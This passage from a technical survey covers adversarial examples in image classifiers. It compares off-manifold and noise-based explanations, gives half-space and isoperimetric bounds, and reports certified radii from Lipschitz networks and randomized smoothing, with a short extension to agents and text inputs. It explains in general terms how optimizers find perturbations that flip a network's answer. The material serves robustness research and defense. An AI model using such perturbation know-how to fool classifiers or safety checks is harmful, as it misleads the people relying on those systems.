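Natural images make up a tiny part of the input space, and researchers often picture them as a curved, low-dimensional surface, or manifold. According to the off-manifold account, adversarial changes move an image away from this surface, in directions where natural data do not vary. Training examples provide little information about the right answer for images off the surface. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary is one version of this idea.

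During training, each example changes a first-layer unit's weights by a multiple of the example itself. So if a pixel is black in every training image, its weights keep their random initial values unless the training method also shrinks all weights. The same is true of the weights' component in any direction perpendicular to all the training images. Random weights alone cause adversarial examples in many untrained networks, including the convolutional ones in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025).

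*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes how the decision boundary might come so close to the data. In this account, the boundary moves quickly towards the image manifold early in training and stays close to it. It then slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Every image ends up a short distance from the boundary, in a direction roughly perpendicular to the manifold. This would explain why adversarial changes are small and look like noise.

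Testing this on photographs is difficult because nobody knows exactly which images are on the manifold. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used computer-generated drawings of curves instead. The network had to decide whether a curve crossed itself. Hidden parameters determined each curve, so Kindermans and Staats could change an image while staying on the manifold and then recompute the correct label.

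A standard image network trained on 66 million drawings of 60 × 60 pixels classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. Pixel changes with a Euclidean norm of 0.15, which are very hard to see, cut this to 12.86%. When attacks changed the drawings' hidden parameters instead of their pixels, the most damaging of nine attack sizes left accuracy at 94.8%. Restricting changes to the manifold therefore removed more than 90% of the adversarial errors. The remaining errors were mostly on drawings that people also find hard.

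Kindermans and Staats then thickened the manifold by adding random noise with a standard deviation τ of 0.08 to every pixel during training. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. The network's design and the number of pixels stayed the same, so neither had made the original instability unavoidable. However, the remedy works less well as images grow. At 120 × 120 pixels, with the attack doubled to keep the change per pixel the same, accuracy was 88.52%. The training set was also about 55 times the size of ImageNet and had exact labels. Kindermans and Staats acknowledge that noise had helped much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

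Two findings suggest that the off-manifold account is incomplete. In the concentric spheres experiment, the errors lay on the manifold, although it has 499 of the 500 dimensions, which leaves almost no room outside it. More seriously, the shifted-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues showed that adversarial changes can carry patterns from natural photographs, so not all of them are purely off-manifold.

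### Geometry or training

High dimension does not make instability unavoidable for image classifiers at the perturbation sizes researchers usually study. The classes are far enough apart for a stable and accurate classifier to exist, and the theorems that would rule one out assume data much more spread out than real images. Changing the labels, the noise in training or the amount of data can increase how far an image can be moved before the classifier's prediction changes, without changing the number of dimensions.

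High dimension still makes stability hard to achieve, because there are many directions in which the training data don't determine a network's answer, and because even very rare errors lie close to most inputs where data are spread widely. No one yet knows how much data and computation a network would need to recognize natural images as stably as people do. A small K is therefore possible in principle for an agent with a learned familiarity check, but its designers can't expect ordinary training to produce one.

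## How rare the unstable points are

Errors can lie close to almost every input and still be very hard to hit by chance. For example, the MNIST networks tested in 2013 withstood random noise far better than much smaller adversarial changes. The relevant risk for an agent that nobody is attacking is the probability that an input crosses the decision boundary, which depends on the stable radius and on the directions in which inputs vary.

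### Random directions and random subspaces

Suppose the decision boundary near an input is flat. Let r be the input's stable radius and d the number of dimensions. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is perpendicular to it and has length r. A change in any other direction moves toward the boundary only by its component along that perpendicular. For a random direction, this component is typically about 1/√d of the change's length, so the change has to be about r√d long to reach the boundary. For a photograph of 150,528 values, that is about 388 times as long as the shortest change.

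*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves this for flat and nearly flat boundaries, along with a more general result for an attacker who can search for the most damaging combination of m randomly chosen directions. These combinations form a random m-dimensional subspace. A unit vector perpendicular to the boundary has a projection of length about √(m/d) onto this subspace, so the smallest change within the subspace that reaches the boundary has length about r√(d/m). Setting m = 1 gives the result for a single random direction, and m = d gives the worst case.

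Because the factor is a square root, being able to search even a few directions helps the attacker a lot. In a photograph, combining ten random directions instead of using one lowers the factor from 388 to 123. An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions (m = 0.01d) needs a change only ten times as long as the worst-case one.

The factor is accurate when m is large, but the change needed to cross the boundary varies widely between single random directions. It is longer than 1.5r√d for about half of them, and about 16r√d or more for the one in twenty most nearly parallel to the boundary.

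Fawzi and colleagues define "nearly flat" using the largest ball that touches the boundary at a given point without crossing it. For large m, the ball's radius must be at least about 5d/m times the stable radius, which is 500 times when m = 0.01d. They could not measure the ball's radius reliably in thousands of dimensions, so they tested the theorem's prediction. For four trained networks, two of them ImageNet classifiers, they found the smallest successful change in a random subspace and divided it by the predicted size, r√(d/m). The ratio averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces with a quarter to a hundredth of all dimensions. This result is compatible with other studies that found strongly curved directions near images, because those directions are few and a random subspace seldom lines up with them.

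Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured how often attacks succeed against networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*. In Euclidean norm, an attack of size ε in a random m-dimensional subspace succeeded about as often as an unrestricted attack of size ε√(m/d), as the theorem predicts. In maximum norm, the equivalent size was εm/d, because each pixel value the attacker controls adds to the shift in the score. An attacker who controls a random tenth of the values must therefore change each of them ten times as much to succeed as often as one who controls them all.

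### The half-space formula

The same geometry links a network's error rate in random noise to its stable radius. Suppose noise adds an independent, normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation τ to every coordinate of x. The noise's component perpendicular to the boundary is then also normal with standard deviation τ, however many dimensions there are. The noisy input crosses a flat boundary when this component exceeds r. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the error rate in noise is

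μ = Φ(−r/τ),

and solving for the distance gives

r = −τΦ⁻¹(μ).

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, call this the half-space model, because the errors fill everything on the far side of a flat boundary. In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier has an error rate of 1% in noise with τ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33τ, or 0.23, away. The typical length of the noise is τ√d, which is 5.54 in 3,072 dimensions, or 24 times that distance. In three dimensions it would be 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error.

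To test the formula on trained networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies. They then used a gradient search to look for the nearest error within a distance of 1. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results were close to the formula's predictions. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

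The fit is looser for individual images. At τ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts an error with that label at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. The error rate for one wrong label therefore doesn't give the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

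Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close to the original inputs as one should expect, given how often the networks misclassify noisy inputs. In two-dimensional slices through the input space, errors found by adding noise and errors found by gradient search often lay in the same connected region.

These regions can be extensive. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise images and altered them until a standard CIFAR-10 network assigned them to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. The resulting images varied substantially in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions tended to be more robust. A region can extend in nearly every direction and still contain very few noisy copies of a given image, as the far side of a flat boundary does.

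### What holds without a flat boundary

The half-space formula assumes a flat boundary, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related bound for errors of any shape. If a network errs on a share μ of the noisy copies of x, and μ is less than one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −τΦ⁻¹(μ). The median equals this limit when the boundary is flat. In the example with a 1% error rate, at least half of the noisy copies must be within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network.

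This limit applies to the noisy copies, not to the original image. Suppose a classifier in 3,072 dimensions makes errors only at points more than 5.71 from x. With τ = 0.1, about 1% of the noisy copies are that far away, so the error rate is again 1%. Most noisy copies are within about 0.2 of an error, as the inequality requires, but the stable radius of x is 5.71. The inequality alone therefore can't prove that clean images have adversarial examples. The evidence that they do, at the predicted distance, comes from the measurements.

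For the five networks Ford and colleagues tested, the median distance from noisy images to the nearest error was already close to the maximum for their error rates. Such a network can become much more stable around noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. To keep the median distance above 5 at τ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵. Training on noise doesn't come close to that rate. A CIFAR-10 network trained with τ = 0.15 labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

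### Classifiers that withstand noise but not attacks

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, showed that random tests can easily miss this instability. They attacked each correctly labelled image by moving it along the gradient of the loss. If the attack succeeded, they also tried 2,000 random changes, each up to a fixed multiple of the attack's length. The table gives their results on test images. For the first three datasets, the figures are medians over networks that each separate two classes. An image counts as fooled by random changes if at least one of the 2,000 changed its label.

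| Images | Fooled by the attack | Of these, fooled by random changes up to 5 times as long | Of these, fooled by random changes up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| FashionMNIST | 53.01% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50 network) | 94.2% | not reported | 2.5% |
| ImageNet (VGG19 network) | 97.07% | not reported | 1.4% |

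Sutton and colleagues proved that a random change of length up to s crosses a flat boundary at distance r with a probability of at most ½(1 − r²/s²)^(d/2). For s = 10r in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the bound is about one in ten million, so 2,000 attempts should almost never succeed. In the experiment they succeeded for 41% of the images, probably because the attack tried only one direction per image and so overestimated the stable radius. If the true radius were 60% of the attack's length, about one in 2,000 random changes would cross the boundary. Curvature may also have contributed.

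The bound shrinks exponentially with d because the total length of the noise is fixed. If the noise per pixel, τ, is fixed instead, the total length grows like √d and the probability of crossing stays at Φ(−r/τ). Higher resolution therefore makes random errors rarer only if the noise per pixel falls or the stable radius grows.

Random changes also reveal the instability if the data come close to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues considered two classes that fill the two halves of a d-dimensional ball. If the halves touch, a typical point is only about 1/√d from the boundary. Noise of a fixed length moves the point a similar distance perpendicular to the boundary, so the chance of changing its label doesn't vanish as d grows. With any fixed gap between the halves, the chance falls exponentially with d. A small margin between the data and the boundary is therefore enough to keep random tests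 from detecting the instability, although an attacker can still cross the margin easily.

Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin conclude in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that testing a system with random changes alone is not enough. A tester can still use noise to estimate the stable radius by increasing the noise until errors become common. The half-space formula gives a radius of about 2.33 times the τ at which 1% of noisy copies fail, and a few thousand copies are enough to find that τ. The estimate depends on the boundary being nearly flat. Ford and colleagues found an exception in an adversarially trained MNIST network, which appears to have learned to round pixels to black or white. It resisted small changes to every pixel better than an ordinary network, but labelled only 78.2% of digits correctly in noise with τ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary one.

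Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately increased the distance to the nearest error. Sutton and colleagues found that it hardly reduced the share of images on which an attack could succeed, and that strong noise lowered accuracy. These findings are compatible because Sutton and colleagues counted any successful attack of length up to 5, so an attack could still succeed on an image whose stable radius rose from 0.5 to 1.

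### How often an agent crosses the boundary

Suppose an agent's camera adds fresh noise with τ = 0.1 at every step, and the image is always 0.5 from a flat boundary. The chance that the noise crosses the boundary is Φ(−5), or about 2.9 in 10 million per step. Over a million independent steps, the chance of at least one crossing is 1 − (1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 25%. An optimizer, meaning any process that searches for an input that changes the network's answer, crosses the boundary every time if it is allowed a change just over 0.5. In 3,072 dimensions, a change of that size is less than a tenth of the typical length of the noise.

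These probabilities depend very strongly on the stable radius, as the following calculation for τ = 0.1 shows.

| Stable radius | Chance of crossing per step | Expected crossings in a million steps | Chance of at least one crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 in 1,000 | 1,350 | almost 100% |
| 0.4 | 3.2 in 100,000 | 32 | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.9 in 10 million | 0.29 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 0.1% |

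The least stable inputs therefore account for most of the errors. If one image in a hundred has a stable radius of 0.3 and the rest have 0.5, the agent should expect about 14 crossings in a million steps, compared with 0.29 if every image had a radius of 0.5.

The calculation also assumes that the noise is independent from step to step. If a scratched lens adds the same random pattern to every frame of an unchanging scene, the expected number of crossings is still 0.29, but the agent has a 2.9 in 10 million chance of erring at all million steps and otherwise never errs.

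For Plaut and colleagues' agent, a crossing by the default learner does limited harm, but if a network serves as the mentor, one wrong answer can mislead the agent repeatedly. Even 0.29 expected crossings could then cause more than one unsafe step on average.

The assumption of σ-smooth inputs covers the range between random noise and an optimizer. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) defines it so that a region with baseline probability q has probability at most q/σ at each step. The expected number of visits to the region over T steps is therefore at most Tq/σ. If the noisy images above are the baseline, q is 2.9 in 10 million for the region where the network errs. With σ = 1, the environment has to follow the baseline, and the limit for a million steps is 0.29 visits. With σ = 0.01, the limit is 29. With σ = q, the environment can draw every input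 from that region, so the assumption gives no protection.

The usefulness of this limit depends on the baseline. If the baseline spreads inputs evenly over all possible pixel values, natural photographs occupy such a tiny region that σ is extremely small for any environment that shows the agent photographs. So the baseline has to resemble the inputs the agent will meet, and the designers need to know how often the network makes mistakes on it.

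### Changes that are not random

The main weakness of these estimates is that natural changes are structured. A shadow or a turn of the camera changes many pixels together, in directions that have little in common with random noise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that many natural variations that cause errors can't be modelled as small changes of bounded norm. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise improved accuracy on noisy images but reduced it on foggy ones.

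Structured changes are more likely than ordinary noise to cross the boundary only if they align with the perpendicular to it better than random directions would. Suppose changes have the same typical length as before, 5.54, but vary in only 40 of the 3,072 dimensions. Their standard deviation in each of those 40 directions is 5.54/√40, or about 0.88. If the directions are random relative to the boundary, the perpendicular has a projection of only √(40/3,072), or 0.114, onto them. The standard deviation towards the boundary is the product of the two, 0.1, which is the same as for ordinary noise, so the chance of crossing at a distance of 0.5 is still about 2.9 in 10 million. If the perpendicular lies entirely within the 40 dimensions, the standard deviation towards the boundary is 0.88, and the chance rises to 28%.

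Attackers can exploit structured directions too. Fawzi and colleagues restricted changes to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions in a photograph. The allowed changes had fewer than 1/200 as many dimensions as the image, yet an imperceptible combination still changed the network's answer. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) cites several successful attacks that search only among low-frequency changes, which vary gradually across an image.

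How well natural changes line up with the perpendicular depends partly on why networks are unstable. If the off-manifold account is right, the perpendicular points mostly away from natural variation, and natural changes would cross the boundary less often than noise of the same length. But Ilyas and colleagues showed that some of the patterns that flip a network's answer also occur in ordinary photographs. To the extent that these patterns vary between scenes, an agent could cross the boundary far more often than the calculation for random noise suggests.

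## Certified radii and the size of stable neighborhoods

The chance that an agent crosses a decision boundary depends heavily on the stable radius. Testers can rarely measure this radius exactly, but they can find upper and lower bounds for it. If a search finds an input at distance D that gets a different answer, the stable radius is at most D. If a proof rules out such inputs within a distance R, the stable radius is at least R, and R is called a certified radius.

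Robust accuracy is also bounded above by attacks and below by proofs. The two bounds nearly meet for a small CIFAR-10 network from 2020 listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. For changes of up to 8/255 in maximum norm, the network kept the correct label on 32.64% of test images under attack, and a proof guarantees the correct label on 32.24%, leaving 0.4% undecided. But the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

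For most robust networks, only the upper limit is known, and a better search for adversarial examples can lower it. The model that leads Bunzel's list fell from 75.28% to 73.10% robust accuracy when testers used a stronger attack. Another entry on the leaderboard fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, and a third from 18.50% to 7.40%.

### Verification

A verifier takes a network, an input x and a distance ε, and tries to prove that no change of size ε or less alters the network's answer. For a ReLU network this is a finite problem. Once the verifier fixes which units output zero, the scores are linear and a solver can find the worst change exactly. If 100 units could be in either state, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Solvers can discard many of them at once, but Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm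 is fast in every case.

An exact verifier can also find the stable radius by repeatedly halving an interval of possible radii. Ten calls narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original width.

Relaxed verifiers are faster but less precise, because they replace the set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler set. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This sum equals |x|, so it never exceeds 1. A verifier that tracks only the range of each unit, 0 to 1, gives an upper bound of 2 for the sum, because it doesn't account for the fact that the two units are never active together. If the label changes at 1.5, the network is stable but the verifier can't prove it. Such errors can grow from layer to layer, which is one reason to train networks to be easy to verify.

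### The margin divided by K

The margin m between the two highest scores, divided by the Lipschitz constant K of their difference, is also a certified radius. If K is instead the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector in the Euclidean norm, the difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast, so the certified radius is m/(√2K). For example, if K = 1 and m = 0.6, the radius is 0.42. Computing the radius takes a single run of the network.

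The loss of precision comes from estimating K. Suppose one layer stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks a perpendicular direction tenfold, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true K is 1. Multiplying the two layers' constants gives an estimate of 100, which makes the certified radius 100 times too small.

Researchers avoid this by building networks from layers whose constant is at most 1. An orthogonal weight matrix is especially useful because it preserves the length of every vector, so multiplying the constants of such layers loses nothing. There are three main ways to get such weights:

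- Add a penalty to the training loss that pushes the weights towards orthogonality, which achieves it only approximately.
- Compute the weights from unrestricted parameters with a formula whose result always has a constant of at most 1.
- Change the training steps themselves so that the weights stay orthogonal throughout.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the third way to train networks with up to two billion parameters. They also replaced convolutions, which combine neighboring pixels using a small grid of weights, with layers that shift some features one position sideways, up or down. They chose shifts because of a theorem that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

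Brau and colleagues point out that a network with K = 1 can give certified radii that are correct but close to zero unless training also enlarges the margins. Common loss functions therefore penalize any margin below √2Kε, where ε is the desired radius. Even with large margins, the certified radius can be smaller than the true distance to the boundary. If the difference between two scores can change at a rate of up to √2 but changes at only half that rate on the way to the boundary, the certified radius is half the distance.

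This method doesn't yet work well for transformers, the networks behind most language models. Their attention layers weight parts of the input by amounts that depend on the input, so no finite K holds for all inputs. On inputs of limited size a finite K exists, but it may be very large. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Certificates for text also need a different measure of distance.

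A learned familiarity check needs a small K to resist attackers, but it also has to keep different situations apart. Rosca and colleagues describe a condition that covers both needs, called bi-Lipschitz continuity:

K₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ K₂‖x − x′‖.

The lower limit gives the constant required by the familiarity check, C = 1/K₁. Orthogonal layers satisfy the condition with K₁ = K₂ = 1. The networks of Hu and colleagues satisfy only the upper limit because some of their units take absolute values, which gives 0.3 and −0.3 the same output.

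### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a more stable one. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation τ to every coordinate of the input, runs the classifier on many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. According to a theorem from 2019, which Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, restate, the majority label stays the same for every change of Euclidean norm below

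R = (τ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

To see why, suppose the input moves by a distance d, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Among all regions that contain a share p_A of the original cloud, a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the move loses the most, and its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/τ). The runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/τ). These two bounds are equal when d = R, so the majority can't change while d is less than R.

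With only two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = τΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the half-space formula for the distance to a flat boundary. This formula only estimates the distance for an ordinary network, but it gives a guaranteed minimum for the majority vote because a flat boundary is the worst case.

For example, if τ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a change of this norm spread evenly over them alters each by 0.003, or about three-quarters of one grey level. The noise used to certify this radius has a standard deviation of 127 grey levels.

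The vote shares are estimates. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% risk of a false certificate. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.9993, which limits R to about 3.2τ. If no label wins clearly, the procedure abstains.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on such noisy images, so researchers often first clean each copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The cleaned copies still differ from real photographs. Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for the noise whose removal most confuses the classifier, then trained the classifier further on the resulting images. At a radius of 1, this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 54% to 64%, while further training with random noise raised it to 59%.

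### Why smoothing fails for the maximum norm

A change of at most ε in each of d values can have a Euclidean norm of ε√d, so a Euclidean radius R guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only R/√d. R has to be 6.1 to cover the usual ImageNet limit of ε = 4/255. With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, that requires a noise level of τ = 2.6, which is more than twice the full range from black to white and hides nearly all of the picture.

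Changing the distribution of the noise can't remove the factor √d. Let z be noise with mean 0 and standard deviation τ in each coordinate, and let s be a list of d signs (±1). The variance of s·z averages dτ² over all lists, so at least one list gives a variance of at most dτ². Fix s to be such a list, and suppose the base classifier answers A exactly when s·(v − x) is below dε/2, where x is the original input and v is the noisy copy. An attacker who moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of its sign raises s·(v − x) by dε. By Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability that a random quantity is far from its mean, the share of votes for A is at least 1 − 4τ²/(dε²) before the attack and at most 4τ²/(dε²) after it.

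If τ is much smaller than ε√d, an almost unanimous vote is reversed. A certificate that uses only the vote shares has to allow for this classifier, so for a fixed vote share and ε, τ must grow at least in proportion to √d. A method that used more information about the base network might avoid this limit.

### Current accuracies

Adversarial training still gives the best results in maximum norm, but it provides no guarantee because the short attacks that produce its training images may miss the worst changes.

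The unmodified leader on RobustBench is a CIFAR-10 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. They trained it on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ operations. To predict what further scaling would achieve, they trained many smaller networks and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and B and E depend on the quality of those images. The first two terms vanish as N and D grow, but E remains. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. People would score about the same, because of the attacked images whose labels no longer fit. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors common in 2024.

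This forecast assumes the training methods of 2024, so better methods could change it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that higher-quality synthetic images make adversarial training more efficient.

The table compares the leading results for each method. The figures for adversarial training come from attacks and are upper limits. The others are certified accuracies, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the given size.

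| Images | Method | Size of change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under changes of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training (RobustBench) | 8/255, maximum norm | 93.68% | at most 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training (Bunzel) | 0.5, Euclidean | 95.51% | at most 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Margin divided by K (Hu and colleagues) | 0.14, Euclidean | 92.7% | at least 81.7% |
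| CIFAR-10 | Margin divided by K (Hu and colleagues) | 0.42, Euclidean | 92.7% | at least 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 0.5, Euclidean | 75.2% | at least 62.8% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training (Bunzel) | 4/255, maximum norm | 78.80% | at most 62.12% |
| ImageNet | Margin divided by K (Hu and colleagues) | 0.14, Euclidean | 57.0% | at least 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Margin divided by K (Hu and colleagues) | 1, Euclidean | 41.0% | at least 22.4% |
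| ImageNet | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 1, Euclidean | 79% | at least 64% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 3, Euclidean | 68% | at least 29% |

Bunzel reports that ordinary networks reach 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The most robust ImageNet model is therefore about 12 points less accurate on unaltered images, and it loses another 17 points under attack. Part of the 12-point gap comes from older network designs, since robust ImageNet models average 8.5 points below ordinary networks of the same design. Bunzel also notes that no model on the leaderboard is newer than 2024, so the adversarial training figures may lag behind the state of the art. The ImageNet figure may be too high, because the model uses the same added component as the CIFAR-10 model that fell from 75.28% to 73.10%.

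Euclidean and maximum-norm results are hard to compare. The certified Euclidean radius of 0.42 on CIFAR-10 guarantees stability only for maximum-norm changes of up to about 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit of 8/255. But it also covers a change of 108 grey levels in a single value, which exceeds that limit.

At a Euclidean distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one network keeps 87.28% accuracy under attack, while smoothing certifies 62.8% accuracy for a different network. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a fairly small network, so only part of the 24-point gap comes from loose proofs.

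On ImageNet, smoothing certifies far more images than the margin method, but it needs thousands of runs per image, and its guarantee has a small probability of failing. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the standard error of their 64% is about 5 points. The noise also lowers ordinary accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a related but larger classifier that labels 88.6% of images correctly without noise, compared with 79% and 68% for the smoothed classifiers in the table.

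All these radii are small for the task, since CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart to allow a stable radius of about 27/255 in maximum norm.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate guarantees only that a classifier's prediction stays the same throughout a neighborhood of x. If the classifier is confidently wrong at x, as Brau and colleagues stress, it stays wrong throughout the neighborhood. Testers can exclude such cases from certified accuracy because they know the correct labels, but a deployed agent doesn't.

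An agent can still compute the certified radius for each new input and ask its mentor when the radius is small. This resembles the rule of asking when the network is unsure, which did well in Plaut's CoinRun experiments. But it doesn't help when the network makes a mistake with a large margin.

With smoothing, the certificate covers the majority vote, not the base network. Suppose the base network mislabels a photograph and every input within 0.01 of it, but labels 99% of the noisy copies correctly. In high dimension, a noisy copy almost never lands that close to the original, so the vote is still correct and R is still 1.16 at τ = 0.5. An agent that computed this certificate but acted on a single run of the base network on the original photograph would still use the wrong label.

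A certificate also doesn't establish whether the norm captures the changes that matter. Suppose the distant traffic light in the earlier driving example fills two pixels and changes from half-bright green to half-bright red, a change with a Euclidean norm of 1. If a network outputs "drive on" for the green frame with a certified radius of 1.16, the certificate proves that it also outputs "drive on" for the red frame.

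Harmless changes can be far larger than any certified radius. If shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes a typical value by 0.05, the norm of the change is about 19. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites earlier work in which small shifts and rotations fooled leading networks, and changes of hue and saturation cut CIFAR-10 accuracy below 10%. Training against small changes also doesn't make networks categorize images as people do, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which examined adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers.

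### From single answers to whole runs

A policy that picks from a finite list of actions classifies situations, so the same methods can certify each action. If the output is continuous, such as a steering angle, an input change of size ε can change the output by at most Kε, where K is a Lipschitz constant of the policy.

Certificates for individual actions can together certify a whole run. Suppose the environment is deterministic and every action in an unattacked run has a certified radius of at least ε. An attacker who alters each observation by less than ε then changes no action, so the run and its total reward stay the same. But every step needs a certificate. If each action independently has a 99.9% chance of being certified, the chance that all 1,000 steps of a run are certified is only 37%. At each uncertified step, an attacker might change the action and lead the agent into new situations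 that need their own certificates. Ten uncertified steps with two possible actions each can lead to 1,024 different runs.

The risk of false certificates also accumulates. At 0.1% per step, one should allow for one false certificate in 1,000 steps. Lowering the allowed risk to 0.001% per step keeps the total over 1,000 steps to at most 1%, and it reduces the largest radius that 10,000 unanimous votes can certify only from 3.2τ to about 3.05τ. Running the network 10,000 times for every action is a greater burden than this small loss of radius.

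Smoothing can also certify the outcome of a run directly. Suppose the agent adds fresh noise to each observation and acts on that single noisy copy, without a vote. Let p be the probability that it avoids catastrophe when nobody interferes. Let B be the attacker's total budget, defined as the square root of the sum of the squared Euclidean norms of all changes during the run. The noise of the whole run forms one long vector, so the argument for a single image applies, and the agent still avoids catastrophe with a probability of at least

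Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/τ).

The limit holds even if the attacker chooses each change after seeing the earlier steps. The component of the noise along the attacker's changes, summed over the run, has the same normal distribution no matter how the attacker divides a fixed budget.

With τ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and B = 0.5, the agent avoids catastrophe with probability at least 91%. The same calculation applies to total reward. If the reward exceeds 80 in 99% of undisturbed runs, it exceeds 80 in at least 91% of attacked runs. If rewards can't be negative, the average reward under attack is therefore at least 72.

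But the attacker must spread this budget across all steps. Over 1,000 steps, B = 0.5 allows a change of only 0.016 per observation. If the attacker can change every observation by 1, B is about 32 and the formula guarantees practically nothing. Certificates for single actions don't weaken this way, provided that every step has one.

Acting on a single noisy copy also affects local generalization of risk. When the noise has standard deviation τ, the probability of any set of actions differs by at most 0.4d/τ between two situations a distance d apart. If a network serves as the mentor in this way with τ = 0.5, replacing its advice in one situation with its advice from the other lowers expected safety by at most 0.8d, however unstable the network is. In the earlier example, where braking and driving on differed in safety by 0.599, the required L falls from about 153 to 0.48. Plaut and colleagues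 assume a mentor whose choice in each situation is fixed, so their proof would need an extension to cover this averaged version of the assumption.

The noise doesn't make the mentor safe. If it causes the mentor to recommend continuing to drive toward a pedestrian in 1% of cases, each such consultation adds about 0.6 percentage points of risk, none of which counts as regret.

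## Language models and stability when inputs are text

A single pixel in a photograph can change by one brightness step, but text has no comparably small change. Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of typically around 100,000. The smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces a whole token. This can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as removing "not" from "do not delete the file" does.

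Edits to text are discrete, so a network is trivially stable at distances below one edit, where the neighborhood contains only the text itself. Within one edit, a text of 20 tokens has about 4.1 million neighbors, and the correct answer is different for some of them. For example, a film review classifier that correctly labels "the film was good" has to change its answer when someone inserts "not" before "good". A changed answer after one edit is therefore a sign of an error only if the edit left the meaning unchanged.

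### Counting edits and comparing embeddings

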